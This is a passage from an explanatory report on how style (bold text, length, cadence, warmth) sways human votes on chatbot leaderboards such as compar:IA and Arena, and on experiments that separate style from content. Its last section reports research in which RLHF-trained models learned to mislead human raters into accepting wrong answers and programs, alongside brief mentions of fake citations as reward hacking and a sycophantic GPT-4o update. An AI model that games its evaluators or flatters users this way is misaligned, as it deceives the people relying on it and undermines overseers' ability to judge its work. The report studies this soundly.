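The most detailed test of style control uses votes from compar:IA, a public service similar to Arena. The French government opened it in October 2024 to collect preferences from French speakers (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Visitors need no account, and many use it at school or university. Its creators call the ranking indicative, partly because visitors choose whether to take part and what to ask.

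In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. Some conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers measured only the text the voter could have seen. The table shows how much the odds of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

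| Feature | Each feature alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |
| Average sentence length | – | – | +2.3%* |
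| Share of long sentences | – | – | −3.6% |

*Not statistically significant. The study did not report significance for the first column.

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features occur together. An answer with many headings usually also has bold text and lists, so a regression that includes only headings attributes the combined effect of all three to headings. The last column covers slightly fewer votes (127,092) and limits extreme differences, but these changes explain little of the drop in the estimate for bold text, which was 20.4% on the same votes when the regression included only formatting features.

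The choice of features can matter as much as the decision to adjust. In the worked example, the model led its rival by 70 points before adjustment. The three estimates for bold text would reduce that lead to 8, 25 or 43 points, assuming the answers matched on every other feature.

Vocabulary variety had the largest positive estimate in the full model. The researchers calculated the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words and averaged it over the answer, so an answer averaging 40 different words per stretch would score 0.8. Unlike simpler measures of variety, this score hardly depends on the answer's length. The estimate stayed positive when they excluded common grammatical words (+11.7%) or capitalised words, a rough way of removing names (+13.3%). But answers that cover more specific points can also use more varied words, so voters may have preferred the content rather than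 the wording.

The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The public compar:IA ranking has its own optional adjustment for length and formatting, which caused similarly large moves in July 2026. Turning it on raised GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Style can move a model a long way in the ranking without deciding most votes, because a consistent advantage can be enough when many models have similar scores. A calculation based on the two models' strengths and the formatting of their answers picked the winner 63.5% of the time. Adding length and all the language features raised this to 64.2%.

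### Did the adjusted rankings get better?

Anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the best model may see its move to first place as a correction. For a more independent check, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with test results that don't depend on votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings put the models in the same order.

| Outside measure | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
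|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the rankings' correlation with all seven outside measures in the study, including the four shown here. The full adjustment lowered it for six of them. All of these changes could be due to chance, so the adjusted rankings may track capability slightly worse, about the same or slightly better. The comparison also left out the most striking cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, because neither had a matching score in the Epoch index.

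These tests mostly measure science, mathematics and programming. A ranking could become a better guide to conversation without matching their results more closely, for instance if it stopped penalising brief but complete advice. The results therefore don't show that style control failed, though they remove one reason for assuming it worked.

Adjusting for formatting brought compar:IA's ranking slightly closer to Arena's. Agreement rose from 0.792 to 0.800 with Arena's raw ranking and from 0.768 to 0.808 with its style-controlled ranking. These changes could be due to chance. As with length-controlled AlpacaEval, closer agreement with another set of human votes would not show that either set measured content quality.

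The estimates also varied with conversation length. In the full model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single user message, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. The estimate for vocabulary variety barely changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters who have seen more of a model may rely less on its formatting, but people choose whether to continue, so those who do may also ask different questions or read more or less carefully than the rest. Only about 11% of the votes came from longer conversations, so a single overall weight mostly reflects reactions to a first answer.

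As in Meta's test with heart reactions, the margins of error are probably too small, because the data don't identify users and one person may have cast dozens of votes. Whole classes also use the service, and their students may vote on similar questions and have similar tastes.

### What the sentence measures miss about cadence

Average sentence length had no statistically significant association with winning once Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for which model wrote each answer. An increase of one standard deviation went with 23.7% higher odds of winning before that adjustment and 2.3% higher odds after it. Models that wrote longer sentences tended to win, but a given model's answers did about as well when their sentences were longer than usual as when they were shorter. The association with sentence length that remained was small, with a higher share of long sentences going with 3.6%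 lower odds of winning.

This doesn't show that voters don't care about rhythm, because average sentence length and the share of long sentences miss much of it. An answer with sentences of 6, 24, 6 and 24 words gets the same values on both measures as one with sentences of 6, 6, 24 and 24 words, though only the first alternates between short and long. The measures also don't record where the stresses fall, whether clauses mirror each other or whether every paragraph ends on a short, quotable line.

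Vocabulary variety doesn't measure rhythm. Repeating the start of each sentence can create rhythm while reducing variety, and a writer with a large vocabulary can still write awkwardly. The researchers had hoped to include a measure of fluency, based on how well a French language model predicts the text, but did not recalculate it for these votes. In earlier data, it had added nothing beyond length and readability. Predictable text is not always rhythmic, so that result is weak evidence about rhythm.

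The effect of an unmeasured style feature stays in a model's score. Suppose a model's cadence wins it 55% of votes against equally good models, an advantage of about 35 points. If its answers have the same length and formatting as the others, style control leaves all 35 points in place. If its cadence usually comes with bold text, the regression may attribute some of the advantage to bold text and adjust every model's score accordingly.

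Measuring cadence would not fully solve this, because a model may write in much the same rhythm all the time. Let $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ be two models' rhythm scores, and suppose that they never change. The part of the formula that compares the models is then

$$\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma(\rho_A-\rho_B)=(\beta_A+\gamma\rho_A)-(\beta_B+\gamma\rho_B)$$

If a model's rhythm, $\rho$, is the same in every answer, a regression on votes can estimate the model's total score, $\beta+\gamma\rho$, but cannot separate its strength, $\beta$, from the effect of its rhythm, $\gamma\rho$. Any value of $\gamma$ fits the votes equally well because the estimated strengths can change to compensate. Separating the two requires models whose rhythm varies from answer to answer, and the assumption that voters react to this variation as they do to a model's constant habits. Style control is therefore weakest for the recognisable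 voice that people associate with a particular chatbot.

### Is style a bias or part of a good answer?

Supporters of style control argue that style can hide the quality of an answer. LMSYS describes a hypothetical model that is often wrong but writes long, attractive and "flowery" answers, and another that is accurate but terse. Users can't tell which model is more accurate from a ranking that combines style and substance. Dubois and colleagues call length a spurious clue, meaning that it helps predict people's choices but isn't what makes an answer good. Such clues become less reliable once developers start to optimise for them.

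Lambert argues that style has value because users gain something when training makes a chatbot more enjoyable. Llama 3's instruction-trained models did very well on Arena, and Lambert attributes this to a more fun personality, since they were more succinct and clever than other models of their time. Another model, Starling Beta, climbed ten places on Arena after preference training. Its answers grew longer, but Lambert thinks the extra length helped raters. However, Lambert says many developers took this kind of training much too far, producing chatty models that did well on automatic tests but few people used.

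Both sides can explain the same votes. Suppose that votes depend on an answer's content quality $q$ and its amount of bold text $s$, so that the log of the odds of winning is $aq+bs$. Suppose also that better answers tend to have more bold text, so that $q$ rises by $c$ on average for each unit of $s$. A regression that can't observe quality gives bold text a weight of roughly

$$\gamma = b + ac$$

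Here $b$ is the direct appeal of bold text and $ac$ is the quality that comes with it. A 19% rise in the odds corresponds to a weight of about 0.17, which could be all direct appeal, all quality or any mixture of the two.

If the weight $\gamma$ reflects only the direct appeal of bold text, the model in the worked example would win just 54% of votes without its extra bold text. If $\gamma$ reflects only quality, the model would still win 60%, and style control would wrongly remove 45 of its 70 points. Collecting more ordinary votes would make the estimate of $\gamma$ more precise but would not separate appeal from quality, because those votes never cover the same answer both with and without the bold text. Separating them requires an experiment that changes only the formatting.

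Length has the same problem, because step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, as LMSYS points out. Formatting and quality may also be linked in the French data, where models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60). But those ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation would appear whether better models used more formatting or formatting itself won votes.

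*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared how well reward models predicted three sets of preferences with and without an adjustment for length and formatting. The adjustment made a clear difference for votes from Arena's visitors and for GPT-4's choices, but little difference for choices by trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines and had their work checked. This is some indirect evidence that careful raters depend less on style, and so that some of its influence on public votes is bias. However, the three sets contained different questions and answers, so the gap may not come only from the raters.

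Zilinskas and colleagues leave the question open and recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together. If a model ranks similarly in both, its position does not depend much on the measured features. If its ranks differ, which one is more useful depends partly on the reader's needs. For example, bold text is no use in a voice assistant, but someone choosing a model to explain medical forms on a screen may want one that uses it well.

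### When a ranking becomes a training target

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, which gives developers a reason to train for whatever its voters like. In April 2025, Arena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement had advertised that version's score of 1417 and called it an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but the model that people could download was a different one.

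Arena released more than 2,000 of the votes with the full answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena then added the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. Meta said it tried all kinds of versions, including ones optimised for chat.

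The episode shows that a developer can tune a model for human votes and promote the result, but not how many points came from style. Meta did not publish the differences between the two models, and the experimental one may also have been better at understanding casual questions. It fell under sentiment control, which is consistent with its tone and emojis having helped it, but that analysis can't establish cause either.

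Developers could also raise their scores on Arena by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 launch. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's strength. To test this, the researchers submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models landed between the two. With uncertainty of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

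In its published reply, Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so their scores were consistent with the models being equally strong. It also rejected a simulated gain of 100 points from private testing, because the researchers had chosen how widely the simulated scores varied. The paper gives this gain as about 100 points from 10 models in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 models in the main text. Arena estimated that the best of 50 models would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would gradually remove the advantage.

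Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a style that voters really like. If voters prefer the most cheerful of 27 versions by 30 points, more votes will only confirm that lead. Arena thinks it is good that testing helps developers find their best model. That is true if votes measure what users need, which is disputed.

Singh and colleagues also tested what developers could gain by training on Arena's data. They fine-tuned a Cohere model on three mixtures of examples and compared the resulting models with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging the answers.

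| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Arena fairly objected that the test used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so it did not measure a gain in Arena's own ranking. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of style. The model may have learned which kinds of question Arena users ask, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on one ranking's type of conversation without becoming more knowledgeable.

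Arena announced three planned changes in response. It would say explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release, and it would clearly mark which models it had retired from voting. When a developer had tested more than ten models at once, Arena would also mark the chosen model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

Style control gives a developer who trains for the adjusted ranking more reason to work on features that the adjustment leaves out. Extra bold text may win votes, but the adjustment subtracts roughly the average effect of bold text. It makes no such deduction for votes won by a more appealing cadence.

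An inaccurate weight gives developers another way to raise a model's adjusted score without changing the content of its answers. Suppose bold text by itself raises the odds of winning by 5%, and the rest of the 19% estimate reflects the better answers that tend to contain it. A developer who removes one standard deviation of bold text then loses a little in votes but gains more from the adjustment, so the model's adjusted score rises by about 22 points.

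## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

Ordinary votes can't show whether answers with bold text win because people like bold text or because better answers contain more of it. An experimenter can find out by changing only the style of an answer and randomly assigning raters to see one version or the other. Researchers call the two versions a counterfactual pair because they differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. One pair can show whether people like a style, but testing whether the style also makes them overlook mistakes takes four versions, with and without a mistake in each style.

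### Sound and flawed, plain and polished

For each question, the experimenter prepares a sound answer and a flawed one, and writes each in a plain and a polished style. Each rater compares one of the four versions with a fixed baseline answer. The experimenter plants the mistakes so that they are the same in both styles, whereas in the earlier experiment on assertive answers, the models made their own mistakes.

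Suppose the four versions win these shares of their comparisons with the baseline (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Flawed | 45% | 58% | 13 points |
| Loss from the flaw | 15 points | 8 points | |

The content effect is the average loss from the flaw, (15 + 8)/2 = 11.5 points. The style effect is the average gain from polish, (6 + 13)/2 = 9.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 13 − 6 = 7 points.

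Here, polish helps the flawed answer twice as much as the sound one and nearly halves the penalty for the flaw. This suggests that polish hides mistakes, since it would help both answers by a similar amount if raters simply enjoyed it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sound plain answer would beat the flawed plain one 65% of the time, but the flawed polished one only 52% of the time.

An interaction in percentage points can be an artefact when win rates are close to 0% or 100%, because the rates have little room to move. The odds are therefore worth checking too. In this example, polish multiplies the odds of winning by 1.29 for the sound answer and 1.69 for the flawed one, so it helps the flawed answer more on both scales.

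The sizes of the two main effects are harder to interpret. Content seems to matter slightly more than style in the example, but a more obvious flaw would have widened the gap and a subtler one would have reversed it. The experiment can therefore show how much a particular kind of polish reduces the penalty for a particular kind of mistake, but not whether people care more about style or content in general.

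Experimenters should also randomize which side of the screen each answer appears on. No rater should see two versions of the same answer, because the contrast would reveal what the experiment is about. Raters also shouldn't be told who or what wrote the answers, since labels alone changed people's choices in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

### A test with a warm chatbot

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used this kind of design to study whether people trust a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, and a chatbot suggested the right answer to three of them. Some people had a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. A model wrote the warm answers by adding emojis and emotional words to the neutral ones, and the researchers gave each the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. People could look up the answers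 elsewhere.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong (*p* = 0.03) and multiplied them by 1.9 when it was right (*p* = 0.057). The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but the results fit a general tendency to agree with a warm chatbot at least as well as they fit the idea that warmth hides errors. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either explanation.

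The analysis also adjusted for how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot, which they reported after seeing its answer. If warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, and the questions therefore easier for it, this adjustment would distort the estimated effect of warmth despite random assignment. A simple comparison of the groups would avoid this problem.

### How many comparisons it takes

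Suppose an experimenter puts the plain and polished versions of the same answer side by side, and raters really prefer the polished one 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 780 independent pairs:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\times\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780$$

Asking raters to compare the two versions of an answer directly takes the fewest comparisons to measure a style effect, but raters may notice that both contain the same information and judge them on style because nothing else differs. Comparing each version with a common baseline avoids this problem, but it takes about four times as many comparisons to detect a five-point difference, because the experimenter has to estimate two win rates and subtract one from the other.

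Interactions take even more comparisons to detect. In the invented example, about 830 comparisons spread over the four versions would be enough to detect the average style effect of 9.5 points, but detecting the interaction of 7 points would take about 6,100. A study large enough to show that people like polish can therefore easily fail to detect that polish hides flaws.

These numbers assume that every judgement is independent, which is not true if raters judge several pairs each. If each rater judges $m$ pairs, and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

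$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If each rater judges ten pairs and the correlation between a rater's judgements is 0.1, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of 1.9, from 780 to about 1,490. Raters do have individual tastes. Miletić and Falk found notable differences between the specialists who compared original research passages with AI-edited ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 judgements from only 544 readers, and their margins of error accounted for the correlation between judgements by the same reader.

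The same problem applies to questions. Thousands of people answering the same six questions would give a precise result for those six, but it might not hold for other questions. Adding questions is often more useful than adding raters.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Writing thousands of matched answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite existing ones. But the model also makes changes nobody asked for. If it corrects typos whenever it polishes an answer, raters who prefer the polished version may be reacting to the spelling.

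Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, dealt with this by rewriting every answer twice. To measure the effect of polish, a model would first make a polished answer plain and then make the plain version polished again. The comparison uses the two rewrites and discards the original:

$$\delta = R(\text{plain, then polished again})-R(\text{plain})$$

Here $R$ is the score each version receives. If an answer starts out plain, the model polishes it and then makes the polished version plain again. The comparison uses these two rewrites, so any unintended changes from rewriting should appear in both and cancel out.

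Reber and colleagues developed the method to find out what reward models respond to. They tested it on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score, and added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that the vowel has no effect.

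Across the whole set of reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite also moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

The researchers proved that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds if the rewriter always corrects typos, but fails if it adds an example when polishing and deletes one when simplifying, because only the polished version would then contain the example. The second is that these changes affect the score by the same amount in either style. This would fail if typos bothered human raters more in elegant answers than in blunt ones.

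RATE was designed for reward models, but human raters can also compare its two rewrites, as they did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). Raters can also compare an original with its double rewrite, which should have the same style and content. If the double rewrite wins much more than half the time, raters like the rewriter's habits. RATE may still estimate the effect of polish correctly, but only for answers with those habits, which may differ from the chatbot's real answers.

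### Hyped research ideas

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) varied style and content on a much larger scale, although their judges were language models. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound more visionary or more certain. Others removed the substance, introduced a logical weakness or added useful detail. A few combined weak content with persuasive wording.

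Four general-purpose models scored the ideas for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. On average, they gave the version with more substance a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs, and they scored a strong idea in plain wording above a weak one in persuasive wording 55.4% of the time. These results are poor, but they are a little further above chance than they look, because a tie counts as a failure. The models also differed widely. When given no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong idea above the persuasive one 94% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 1% of the time.

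To measure the effect of style alone, Ji and colleagues compared each restyled idea's score with the score of a neutral paraphrase. As in RATE, both texts had been through a rewriter. But they averaged the size of the differences and ignored their direction, so a judge that scored inconsistently would appear biased even if it preferred no style. The largest differences were in scores for clarity, which a change of style can actually affect.

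Asking the judges to consider the influence of style raised the strong idea's win rate only from 55.4% to 57.1%. Giving them the output of a separately trained model, which identified the style and what to disregard, raised it to 89.9%.

The results for style depend on whether the rewrites kept the content. Two annotators compared a sample of the rewrites with the source ideas on points such as the research question, the method and the claimed contribution. According to the paper's text, 93.1% of 320 pairs kept their scientific substance, but its table gives 92.5% of 240 pairs, possibly because it omits two of the styles. The share ranged from 87.5% for the most heavily hyped versions to 97.5% for simple paraphrases.

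The rewriter was therefore least reliable where the style changed most. The figure for each style comes from only 40 pairs, so the true rate for the hyped versions could plausibly be from 74% to 95%. If 12.5% of the polished answers in the invented example had lost something as important as the planted flaw, their win rate would be about 2 points too low. An error of that size would matter much more for a 5-point effect than for a 13-point one, where it would make little difference.

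The table also doesn't cover the versions that combined weak content with persuasive wording. These most need checking, because a rewriter can repair a flaw while polishing the text around it. If the rewriter changed "thaw it on the counter" to "thaw it in the fridge", the polished answer would win more often because the mistake was gone, but the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the polish had hidden the mistake.

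### When a rewrite changes more than the style

Some changes to content are easy to spot. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a chatbot's reply more positive. In the original, the chatbot said it didn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asked the user to clarify. The rewrite cheerfully explained what Task Rabbit is, so it was a different and probably more useful answer. In another case, the model turned a list of recommended musicians into a list of "criticisms" with the same names.

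A change in certainty, such as from "this may help" to "this helps", is easier to miss. Ji and colleagues counted "overconfident" rewrites as changes of style, and annotators judged that 92.5% of them preserved the substance. Under a stricter check, many of the missing hedges would have counted as lost content.

To catch both problems, an experimenter can list every claim in the source, including its hedges, and have someone who doesn't know the results mark each one as kept, changed or missing in the rewrite. The checker should also look for new claims and confirm that any planted flaw is still there. A separate group can compare how certain the versions sound without knowing where they came from. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how AI rewriting distorts certainty, people read pairs of texts making the same claim and marked which one sounded more confident. They first had to agree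 with the majority on at least four of five practice pairs. This screening is a sensible way to find careful readers for a content check, but it would be a bad way to recruit raters for the main experiment because it could exclude people with unusual tastes.

Another way to keep the content the same is to limit what the chatbot can say. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly and a direct chatbot that helped people with a navigation task. Both could reveal only a fixed route, one step at a time, so neither could give a better one. The researchers confirmed that the two chatbots' language differed consistently.

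Asking a chatbot for one style can change other aspects of its style, even if the content stays the same. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, tested 13 style instructions, such as "friendly" and "professional", on eight models. They kept answers to a similar length and had an AI judge compare each styled answer with a neutral one. The styled answers' win rate on styles the instruction hadn't mentioned differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B was told to be friendly in everyday conversation, the judge rated its answers more professional than the neutral ones only 37.6% of the time.

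Correcting a side effect tends to weaken the intended style. When Cho and colleagues asked for a combination such as friendly but also professional, the affected style moved 28.5 points in the right direction on average, but the main style lost 13.5 points. The models wrote a new answer each time instead of rewriting a fixed one, so some of these shifts may come from differences in content. An AI judge's ratings may also reflect connections between styles that people don't see.

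An experimenter can detect unintended changes in style by having people rate each version on several traits, including ones that should stay the same. If the friendly version also seems less professional, the experiment has measured the combined effect of both changes. The ratings also show whether the intended change was strong enough. In the test by Yazan and colleagues, people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm.

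It is hard to change the tone of some answers without changing their content. Reber and colleagues found this with a chatbot's question about whether a user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. The question expressed no feeling, so GPT-4o added some to make a negative version, which asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Other answers have no neutral version because the tone is part of the help, as in a reply to someone whose dog has just died.

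Readers can flag these cases by marking whether each version sounds like something a person might naturally write in that situation. If any version doesn't, experimenters should drop the whole set, since removing only the awkward version would leave different questions in different conditions. They should also report how many sets they dropped and on which topics, because if most of the emotional questions are gone, the results apply mainly to factual ones.

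### Changing only the cadence

Polish usually combines rhythm with warmth, vocabulary, formatting and confidence. To isolate rhythm, an experimenter needs two versions that match on everything else. This is possible in a short answer about freezing milk:

- "Before freezing, leave room in the container, because milk expands. After thawing in the fridge, shake the container, because fat separates."
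- "Leave room in the container before freezing, because milk expands. Because fat separates, shake the container after thawing in the fridge."

Only the first version has mirrored sentences. Both use the same 21 words, split into sentences of 10 and 11 words, so any consistent preference must come from word order.

Word order can affect more than rhythm, though. The first version makes the sequence of steps clearer, and the second emphasizes the fridge more. Raters should therefore also rate how easy each version is to follow. If they prefer the mirrored version only when they find it clearer, its cadence is helping them understand.

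Experiments on verse show that this kind of control is practical. *Parallelisms and deviations* (Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) used 96 German poems, humorous couplets and proverbs. Each had four versions: one with rhyme and a regular metre, one with only rhyme, one with only a regular metre, and one with neither. The paper illustrates the changes with Shakespeare's line "All days are nights to see till I see thee". Replacing "thee" with "you" removes the rhyme, and replacing "till" with "until" breaks the metre.

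In the study, 282 people read the texts, each in only one of its versions, and gave 25,261 ratings. Rhyme had the strongest effect on every rating, including how beautiful and how comprehensible people found the text. Metre by itself significantly affected only comprehensibility. The control wasn't perfect, because removing rhyme or metre often made unusual word order more normal, and the altered proverbs were typically a word or two longer.

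Metre did have a clear effect in an earlier experiment. In *Aesthetic and Emotional Effects of Meter and Rhyme in Poetry*, Obermeier, Menninghaus and colleagues (2013) played 17 people recordings of an actor reading 60 German stanzas. Some recordings used real words and others used invented ones with the same vowels, which removed the meaning but kept the sound. Regular metre and rhyme each made people like the stanzas more, while whether the words were real made no significant difference. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people can enjoy a cadence even when there is no content. The actor's voice may have made the metre more noticeable than it is on the page.

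Both experiments asked how people felt about verse, but a chatbot's user usually wants advice or information. A test with chatbot answers could still borrow their methods. Obermeier and colleagues had 40 people rate how regular the rhythm of stanzas sounded, then chose the 60 stanzas with the biggest contrast between versions. Menninghaus and colleagues counted repeated patterns of sound, grammar and meaning per syllable. This measure of cadence doesn't automatically rise with length, but it would have to be adapted to prose.

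The test should pair each cadence with both accurate and flawed content, as in the two-by-two design, and include different kinds of reader. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of AI and human creative writing, found that sentence rhythm was important in explaining one group of readers' preferences. That group strongly favoured human texts, which often had more varied rhythms. The texts differed in many other ways, so the study doesn't show that rhythm caused the preference, but it is a reason not to expect every reader to like the same cadence.

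Raters would also need to read more than one answer, because a pleasant cadence can become tiresome with repetition. The experimenter could give one group a long series of answers with the same cadence and another a series with varied cadences, then have both judge the same final pair. If the first group likes the repeated cadence less than the second does, single comparisons overestimate how much people will enjoy it in daily use.

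## Measures that do not depend on which answer people like

A counterfactual pair can show how much people like a style, but not whether the answer they chose was true or helped them. To find that out, an evaluator needs a measure that doesn't depend on which answer people prefer.

Suppose a user spends ten messages getting a chatbot's help with a refund for a cancelled train. An evaluator could check whether everything the chatbot said about the refund rules was correct, or have an expert mark the conversation against a rubric. The evaluator could also see whether the user submitted a valid claim, or ask a month later whether the money arrived.

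| Measure | What it can capture over many messages | Main cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each claim | Contradictions, and whether the chatbot corrects its own mistakes | Time to look everything up | Missing information, tone, true but useless advice |
| Expert rubric | Whether the chatbot asked about the ticket type and remembered the reply | Experts to write and apply the criteria | Anything the rubric's writers didn't think of |
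| Task completion | Whether the conversation as a whole led to a valid claim | Access to what the user did next | Conversations with no clear goal |
| Later rating | Whether the advice worked | Waiting, and persuading people to reply | Luck, poor memory, people who don't reply |

### Checking claims one by one

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a good example of what raters miss. Telling a well-sourced answer from one that only looks well sourced requires checking the sources, and preference collection usually skips this time-consuming step.

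The share of claims that are correct is a poor measure by itself, because it favours chatbots that say little. A chatbot that makes four claims, all correct, scores 100%. One that makes ten and gets nine right scores only 90%, although it has told the user more than twice as many true things. An evaluator can correct for this by listing what the user needed to know and counting how much of it the chatbot supplied.

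Scoring a conversation for accuracy also requires deciding how to count mistakes that the chatbot later corrects. If it gives the wrong deadline in its second message and corrects it in its sixth, the mistake may be harmless, unless the user has already acted on it. A wrong deadline should also count for more than a wrong founding date for a railway company.

### Whether the advice worked

Task completion reflects the whole conversation, but it also depends on the user and the problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic. Randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot evens out such differences, but only in large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful claims from 60% to 65%, an evaluator would need about 1,470 users per version.

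The outcome has to be something the user wanted for its own sake, such as a refund. Continued use of the chatbot doesn't count, because users of GPT-4o's sycophantic update also came back more often.

Later ratings can reverse a result. *RLHS* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took some of the consequences into account. People talked to one of the versions before deciding whether to buy something. At first, the version trained on immediate feedback had a marginally higher satisfaction score, at 3.74. After participants learned more about the consequences of their decision, they gave a second rating. Satisfaction with that version dropped significantly, and the other version scored higher, at 3.71.

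These participants learned the consequences during the experiment. Real users may wait weeks to learn them, and those who got their money back may be more willing to answer a survey. Contacting a random sample and following up with people who don't reply would reduce this bias. It also helps to ask whether the refund arrived before asking about satisfaction, because someone who remembers a charming chatbot may rate it generously. Neither answer shows which of the ten messages affected the outcome.

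### Counting the wrong answers that raters accept

Preference training could also make wrong answers harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Using questions with known answers, they compared how often a model was right with how often people thought it was right, before and after RLHF.

One task used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program and raters had ten minutes to test it. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

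The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena or one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how raters checked programs.

| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
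| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three tests. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses equally hard questions.

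The first two rows also show where the extra approval went. If the share of correct answers doesn't change, the increase in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers, is

$$\frac{\Delta\text{approval}+\Delta\text{error rate}}{2}$$

For programming, this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.3 points, so essentially all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the Arena reward, the figure is 8.4 of the 9.4 points.

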